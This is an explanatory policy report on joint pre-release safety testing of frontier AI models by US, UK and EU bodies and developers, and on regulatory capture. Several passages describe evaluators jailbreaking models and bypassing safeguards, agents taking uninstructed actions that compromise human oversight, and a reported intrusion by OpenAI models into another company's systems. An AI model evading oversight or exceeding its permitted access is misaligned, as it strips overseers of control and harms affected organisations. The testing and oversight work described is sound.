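# Joint review of frontier AI risks by governments and developers, and the danger of regulatory capture

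## What joint review involves and what capture means

In joint review of frontier AI, a government body and an AI company together assess the dangers of a new model before the company releases it. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and the developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for government oversight, instead defined frontier models by their potential dangers, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or evading human control. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, so developers' staff have helped develop the idea from early on.

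The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

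A joint review usually starts when a developer has finished a model and has a release date in mind. A government team examines the model for a few weeks, and then somebody tells the public whether it is safe enough. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, provides for up to 30 days with models that have advanced cyber capabilities. The government team depends heavily on the developer, which holds the model, knows how it behaved during training and has often already written down which dangers matter. The developer also stands to lose money if the model is judged unsafe. Outsiders can therefore fairly ask whether they have good reason to believe the assessment, or whether the government is repeating the company's account of the risk.

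### The six steps of a review

The reviewers first choose which harms to look for and write a risk model, which sets out how the AI model could lead to harm: who acts, by what steps, how likely each step is and how bad the result would be. Their assumptions can greatly change the estimated risk before any testing begins. Suppose, for example, that a would-be poisoner must complete four steps, with a one-in-ten chance of success at each. One attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If an AI model raises two of those chances to one in two, one attempt in 400 succeeds, a 25-fold increase. If the reviewers assume that the model can help with only one step, they calculate a fivefold increase instead. Developers usually bring their own list of harms and risk model. A government can also write its own, and it probably knows more than any company about attackers and past plots, since much of that knowledge is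 secret. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

A threshold is the level of capability or risk that should trigger extra safeguards, a delay or a refusal to release. Developers tend to write thresholds into their own safety policies, and an evaluator that accepts them is judging the model by the company's own standard. A government can also set a threshold alone. Under EO 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch an error. The threshold determines which models the government asks to see early, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing them.

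Developers have the most power over evaluators before a model's release, because nobody else can supply it. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, so that its staff can measure everything the model can do, including what it would refuse to do for a customer. Developers can also decline to provide a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies; it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. An evaluator working without the developer can wait for the release and open an ordinary account. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, did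 this in spring 2026, when it tested the four models without telling their developers.

The evaluators then run the tests, and the results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. In the GAO's tests, all four products at first refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the safeguards worked. The GAO's investigators kept going, got around the safeguards on every product and obtained usable information for an attack from each in less than 12 hours. An evaluator can write its own test questions, keep them from the developer, hire specialists and work in classified rooms, but it mostly needs the developer for fine-tuning and for advice on which tools suit a new model. Testing methods are also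 still unsettled. In October 2026, UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear during the training and evaluation of frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

Interpreting test results can go wrong in several ways. If a model fails a task in all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Someone has to judge whether the model lacked the ability or the test software broke, and the developer often knows best because it has seen earlier versions fail in the same way. It can also be unclear how much the AI contributed. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO's investigators built their attack plans from the products' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and that OpenAI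 asked which details had come from where. The question was reasonable, since a plan that a competent investigator could have written unaided is little evidence of what the AI can do. An evaluator can do the statistics alone, and it can have independent experts review the output, as the GAO did.

In the last step, somebody publishes the findings or decides on the release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the assessed risk to determine whether and how a developer deploys a model, from unrestricted release to no release. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer makes that decision, and the evaluator can advise, warn or publish. Little has been published lately in the United States. CAISI has stopped making its research public, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which gives the centre a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards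 for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Four degrees of closeness

People use "working with industry" for arrangements that have little in common. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

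- Developer's report only: the company tests its own model and the government reads what the company wrote.
- Shared access: the company hands over the model, and the evaluator runs its own tests and draws its own conclusions.
- Shared methods and conclusions: the two sides settle on tests together, compare results and try to arrive at one reading of them.
- Joint training: evaluators' and developers' staff learn or practise together, through courses, exercises, secondments or shared research.

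Joint training here means the training of people. It has nothing to do with training an AI model, though the word invites the confusion.

Real arrangements combine these degrees. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as a basis for testing, which is shared access. It says they also provide a basis for information-sharing, collaborative research, the development of best practice and voluntary product improvements, which go well beyond shared access. A single review can also use different degrees for different subjects. An evaluator might test a model's hacking skills itself but rely on the developer's account of whether the model tries to escape oversight, because testing for that requires the company's internal records.

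As an evaluator works more closely with a developer, it learns more but loses some independence. Officials who rely only on a developer's report may miss a fault because they never saw the model. If the two share methods, officials see far more, but both parties miss whatever the methods miss. Joint training has longer-lasting effects than a shared test, which ends with the review, because people carry the habits of thought they pick up on a six-month secondment into the next review.

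### Evaluators and regulators

A government evaluator is a public body that tests models, while a regulator has legal power to impose requirements, bans or fines. CAISI and UK AISI are evaluators without such power. The American reviews are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act against their developers.

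In older industries, one agency often both tests products and sets safety standards. The Associated Press contrasts AI with the car industry, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the data and uses it to set safety standards.

The distinction changes what a company gains from capture. A company that captures a regulator gets favourable rules, or lax enforcement of strict ones. An evaluator doesn't set or enforce rules, so a company that captures one gets favourable findings, which can mislead the ministers, customers and regulators who rely on them.

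### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions are steered away from the public's interests and towards those of the industry it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the steering must be consistent or repeated, and that the industry must intend it and act to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

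Capture can be material, informational or cultural. Material capture works through self-interest. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) lists bribes, an agency's dependence on firms for its funds, pressure through friendly legislators, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. Information capture works through dependence on facts and analysis that only the industry can supply. (*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses the phrase more narrowly, for interested parties overwhelming an agency with more material than it can process.) Cultural capture works through shared background, status and ways of seeing a problem, without bribes or pressure. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, defines it as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the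 firms they regulate and marginalise other viewpoints.

Definitions of capture differ on whether it requires intent. Wagner holds that information capture can occur even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency, and Kwak concedes that cultural capture is not always capture in the strict sense. An evaluator might pass a dangerous model because it could not check the developer's figures. Carpenter and Moss would not call that evaluator captured unless the developer had worked to keep it in that position, but the public would still be misled. Dependence on the developer therefore matters even where nobody can show capture, though a charge of capture needs evidence of more than dependence.

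Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and policy, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common. An evaluator under some industry influence may still be worth having, and proof of that influence is not enough to decide whether to close it, reform it or leave it alone.

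### Agreement and credibility

When an evaluator and a developer agree that a model is safe enough, their agreement is not evidence of capture or confirmation that they are right, though critics are quick to infer the first and the two parties the second. Two competent teams measuring the same thing should agree most of the time, and if most models really are below the threshold, honest reviews will mostly please the developer. According to Carpenter and Moss, the fact that an industry benefits from regulation is "deeply insufficient" for a judgment of capture.

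Agreement between a developer and an evaluator does not establish that their judgment is accurate either. Suppose an evaluator passes 95 of every 100 safe models and 20 of every 100 dangerous ones. A safe model is then almost five times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass gives the public some reassurance. If the evaluator instead passes 90 of every 100 dangerous models, because its tests miss whatever the developer's tests miss, the ratio drops to about 1.06 and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. An outsider who sees only that the two parties agree cannot tell which kind of evaluator did the review.

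Outsiders can examine how an assessment was produced. It is credible if it could have come out unfavourable, if others can check it, and if the reviewers do not lose out by reporting bad results. To meet the first condition, reviewers need to specify in advance a result that would count against the model and test thoroughly enough to find it. Others can check the assessment without full publication, which would be reckless for weapons-related tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving this job to federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers concerned. Evaluators who report bad results can lose funding, their careers or access to models. Whatever the reasons for the decisions Kelly reported, UK AISI's staff now know that a developer can withhold its next model from them.

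The GAO's covert tests do well on two of these conditions. They could have come out either way, and the GAO answers to Congress and did not need the developers' cooperation. The tests do worse on checking, because the GAO withheld its prompts and its methods of getting past the safeguards, and did not say which product gave which answers. It also ran only one test on each product. According to MeriTalk, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance. The tests came after release, when anyone with an account could have tried the same thing.

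## Arrangements in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

American and British evaluators see a model before its release only if the developer agrees. Developers in the European Union have legal duties to the AI Office, but around the time of release they need only send it documents about the model. The United States has two overlapping arrangements: CAISI's agreements with individual companies and a framework under a June 2026 executive order. The terms of both are only partly public.

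### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. The Congressional Research Service notes gaps in the agreements, which didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

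CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which clauses had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes helped or hurt the developers. Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, collaborative research and best practice. CAISI needs developers to keep talking to it to do that job, but its tests may produce findings that they dislike.

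Developers supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can learn little from these versions about how hard the usual safeguards are to defeat, and they need the release version to find out. Because the developer prepares the altered version, CAISI has to trust that it is otherwise the same model.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons and attack methods without revealing it to the company. Staff from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Their help is probably important to CAISI, which has only $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and could hardly employ specialists in every kind of weapon.

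NIST's figure of "more than 40" evaluations is decent evidence that developers hand models over, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about how thorough the tests were. NIST gives the figure straight after describing agreements that cover tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so some of the 40 may concern models that anyone could already use. NIST did not list the models in its announcement, break the total down by type of risk or say how often a developer changed something as a result.

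### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which deals with unreleased models, assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, with a deadline of 60 days. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies they must consult, although NIST's CAISI had announced its new agreements a month earlier.

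Clause 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. NIST is not on this list. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it can usually comment on federal standards.

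The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. As the order is worded, a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help to someone making a pathogen would fall outside the designation. The government would have to identify that risk through CAISI's agreements.

**Clause 3(b): voluntary access.** The same officials must design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", which makes the companies co-authors of the procedure for reviewing their own products. There is a practical case for this, since a voluntary procedure that no company will join is useless. The framework has three parts:

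- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. The order doesn't oblige them to ask.
- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

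The order counts the 30 days back from the date a developer's partners get the model. Some accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), wrongly count back from public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to electricity companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order's wording, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. On the mistaken reading, it would get the model on 1 September, the same day as the electricity companies. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government a model three days before its partners get it still complies with the text. The clause sets no clear date for a developer that releases straight to the public without any partners.

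**Confidentiality.** The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't spell them out. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms closely before opting in. The nondisclosure terms matter just as much to outsiders, because they could determine whether an evaluator may tell anyone that a model did badly. Companies also have real secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and it warns that a government store of such details would attract attackers. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that wants legal protection has to get it from another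 law or a contract.

Clause 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The bar applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The government used other powers in the same month. According to Forlini, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before they became available again. A developer can therefore decline a review under the order, but officials have other ways to stop a release. Ropes & Gray also expects informal pressure on companies that stay out while their competitors take part.

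If the arrangement works, it may be because of that kind of pressure. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a voluntary design could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August 2026 that the framework had been finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be true if Semafor's sources meant the final text. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, so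 it may have changed less in practice than the secrecy suggested.

White House staff went through the document with companies on 4 August. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Nobody could scan or photograph the text, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that participants were relying largely on memory. The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. Asked about this, the official told Axios that the government didn't have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

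Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people at or near that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside it.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, only some employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.
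- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This makes the findings more relevant to what customers will use, but it also means that testers find serious problems when the developer has a launch date and little time to fix them.

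The loose definition matters most for who starts a review. A source in Axios' September report paraphrased the government's message to companies as "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. If that paraphrase is accurate, the developer in effect decides whether its model is covered, at least until the NSA applies its classified threshold. A developer that judged its model to be just short of the frontier would have no reason to ask for a review, and the government might not learn of the model until its release.

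The White House has also not revealed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, as Wang (2026) noted in August in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would. In September, companies that had seen the final text were still asking how to approach the government and who would review their models. The text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, a gap that became obvious after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July.

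Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' worry that Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start in the AI race. Keeping a cyber benchmark secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold and an attacker could learn what officials fear. Those reasons hardly apply to who reviews a model, or for how long. Outsiders who don't know the procedure can't tell whether a review followed it.

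### American changes since late September

The administration has since added several voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes layers of internal controls and audits that the companies would set up themselves. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories accepted dates that included 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* broadly welcomes the accord but objects that it leaves the government's role unclear, including when officials may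 intervene and with what tools.

On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), it is considering whether developers should have to report incidents. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central term, "control incident", as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies ask developers to share details of such incidents and of near misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue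 voluntary SI incident practices*. This could give evaluators information that a few weeks of testing would not, provided developers notice the incidents and choose to report them.

By November, CAISI had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

None of these steps requires developers to show the government a model, but a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to review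 the models for cyber threats and risks involving chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, they could release the model anyway, so an understaffed reviewer could end up approving models by default. The bill went to committee, and American review remains voluntary for now.

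### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory right to see any model. Its access grew out of promises that leading developers made around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when they and several governments agreed to cooperate on testing models before and after release. The institute's budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, by the Associated Press' figures, but the money doesn't give it a right to test models, as Kelly's report of withheld models suggests.

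The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are not legally binding, and they cover much more than safety, because the government that tests the models also wants the companies to invest in Britain and improve its public services. The memorandum with OpenAI includes a programme for sharing technical information about capabilities and security risks. Google DeepMind's partnership with UK AISI covers shared access to models, data and ideas, joint publications, and research on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. This partnership comes close to joint training, since staff from both organisations work on the same problems over a long period.

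The published terms are general and don't guarantee UK AISI a fixed number of days with each new model, specify which versions it will receive, or establish who makes the final decision on publication. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published results from their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute had a right to publish those results or needed the companies' consent.

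### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and the Commission can also designate a model itself. Unlike the NSA's threshold, this one is public, and a company can calculate whether its model exceeds it. However, the amount of computing used in training is only an indirect indication of what a model can do.

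Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

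A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office two main documents. One is its safety and security framework, which sets out how it identifies risks, which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches those levels. The company sends this within five business days of confirming it. The other is a Model Report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the EU market. In some circumstances the company may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so customers may have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report.

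The Model Report has to contain a good deal that American and British developers can keep to themselves:

- the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk modelling, which must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- a description of its evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
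- reports from independent external evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

The company writes the risk model and the AI Office reads it. The random samples give officials a small check on the company's summary of its own tests, but five samples from an evaluation with thousands of runs would reveal only a fairly common fault. If one run in 100 went badly wrong, five random samples would miss the fault 95 per cent of the time. External evaluation is the stronger safeguard, but the Code lets the company go without it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

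Unlike the White House framework, the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, as Axios noted. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. Companies that sign the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

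The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the AI Office can send a developer a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must supply and the deadline. The developer risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92, if the answers are insufficient or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can also demand access to the model through its programming interface or by further technical means, including its source code. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable power.

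The Act nevertheless has no equivalent of the American 30-day period for officials to test a model before its release. Its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. In practice, the AI Office may first learn what a new model can do from the developer's own report, and then has to decide whether that report justifies asking for more.

### The terms compared

The table shows the terms as of early December 2026. "Not public" means the parties may have agreed on something but have not disclosed it.

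| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 framework | UK AISI | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreement with each company | Executive order; voluntary framework, unpublished | Voluntary access; non-binding memoranda | Binding EU law; voluntary Code as one way to comply |
| Who starts a review | The developer, by supplying a model | The developer, by asking whether its model is covered | The developer, by agreeing to a test | The developer, by notifying the Commission; the AI Office can also open an inquiry |
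| What the developer hands over | The model, often with reduced or no safeguards | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities, preferably close to their release version | Models and technical information, case by case | Framework, Model Report and incident reports; access to the model on demand |
| For how long | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Not public | No fixed test period; Model Report due at market release, or up to 15 business days later |
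| Who may publish | Not public; CAISI has stopped publishing | Not public; the cyber benchmark is classified | UK AISI has published some results; its rights are not public | The developer publishes summaries where necessary; confidentiality rules bind the AI Office |
| May the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes, though the government keeps its other legal powers | Yes | It may refuse to sign the Code, but not to meet its duties under the Act |

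## The case for reviewing models together

Supporters of joint review argue that no single organisation knows enough to assess a frontier model's dangers. The developer knows how it trained the model, and governments have secret information about threats. A test designed without both kinds of information can easily miss the risk.

Suppose intelligence officials know that several groups tried to make a certain weapon and all failed at the same obscure step. A company that doesn't know this might ask its model hundreds of textbook questions and none about that step. The officials, who have little experience with the model, might word their questions badly, get a poor answer and conclude that the model can't help. Both would then approve a model that could supply what the groups had lacked.

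Developers themselves argue for joint review. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in "cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, and threat modeling". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) goes further, saying that frontier development "must happen in close collaboration with allied governments". The evaluators mostly agree. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. It adds that the work required in-depth access, including to tools and safeguard details that the companies keep private. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, director Chris Fall defended them as a way to scale up "independent,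 rigorous measurement science", according to NIST.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept the premises of the case for joint review, but their argument in *From Principles to Rules* supports learning from developers more than reaching conclusions with them. They assume that developers "are best placed to innovate on safety practices" and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but also that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They would have regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how companies comply, and urgently build up their own expertise.

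### The tests of late 2024

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the institutes published an unusually full account of their work.

The word "joint" refers mainly to the two governments. Each institute ran its own tests, then helped the other with methods and interpretation. The developers provided access for a limited period and heard the initial findings before release. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that staff first ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might be holding the model back. They corrected the prompts and software before running the full set.

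In many tests the model worked as an agent. A program sent it the task and a record of its progress, carried out the command it proposed, returned the result, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the American hacking tests of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The scores below come from the two summaries by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the best score among the older models the institutes tested for comparison, some of which came from the same developer.

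| Test | Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet's 32.5 per cent is 13 challenges out of 40, one fewer than the best rival solved. o1 solved 18, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. The published accounts also differ on one figure. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that the model scored 46 per cent on the apprentice-level challenges, the same as the best rival. The discrepancy is minor, but outsiders can notice it only because the institutes published both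 documents.

US AISI found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. But with access to bioinformatics software, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A tester without the software would have badly underestimated the model. UK AISI kept its biology findings private for both models.

The institutes also tried to defeat Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI succeeded in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. The institutes published these results even though they were unflattering to Anthropic, but they did so four weeks after the model's release.

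The 2024 work supports the argument about secret knowledge only in part. For o1, US AISI had help on hacking from specialists at the National Security Agency and CISA, and on biology from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. The hacking specialists read records of the models' attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Few companies could assemble such a group. UK AISI had also developed 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately. But much of the remaining testing used public tests that OpenAI or Anthropic could have run on their own.

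The evaluation of o1 gives better support to the argument that evaluators need the developer's help. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The evaluators adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. OpenAI's engineers were probably best placed to say which failures were faults of this early version, which also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

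The institutes wrote that nobody should take the results of the two tests as an indication of whether either model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and noted that the scores might understate what the models could do, because the institutes had spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost.

### Work on safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the two institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for longer and spent more of their time looking for flaws the companies could fix. This work came much closer to shared methods than the 2024 tests had.

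CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for a user, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI's staff at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them, but after further work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. A shorter test might have ended before they discovered their mistake. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

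UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, model variants without some of the usual restrictions, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and in response OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and how it trains its classifiers (AI systems that here sort content as harmful or harmless).

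Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. It also gave them models with protections ranging from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores during testing. Government testers found flaws before and after deployment. Anthropic says it fixed some individually, and that one led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness.

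These results support the case for cooperation. An outsider with an ordinary account would have needed far longer to find the same flaws, and might have missed some of them. OpenAI concedes that the findings also make the practical danger look greater than it is, since real attackers have none of the access that UK AISI had. The company says that by the end of the testing, anyone developing a general way around the full system would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

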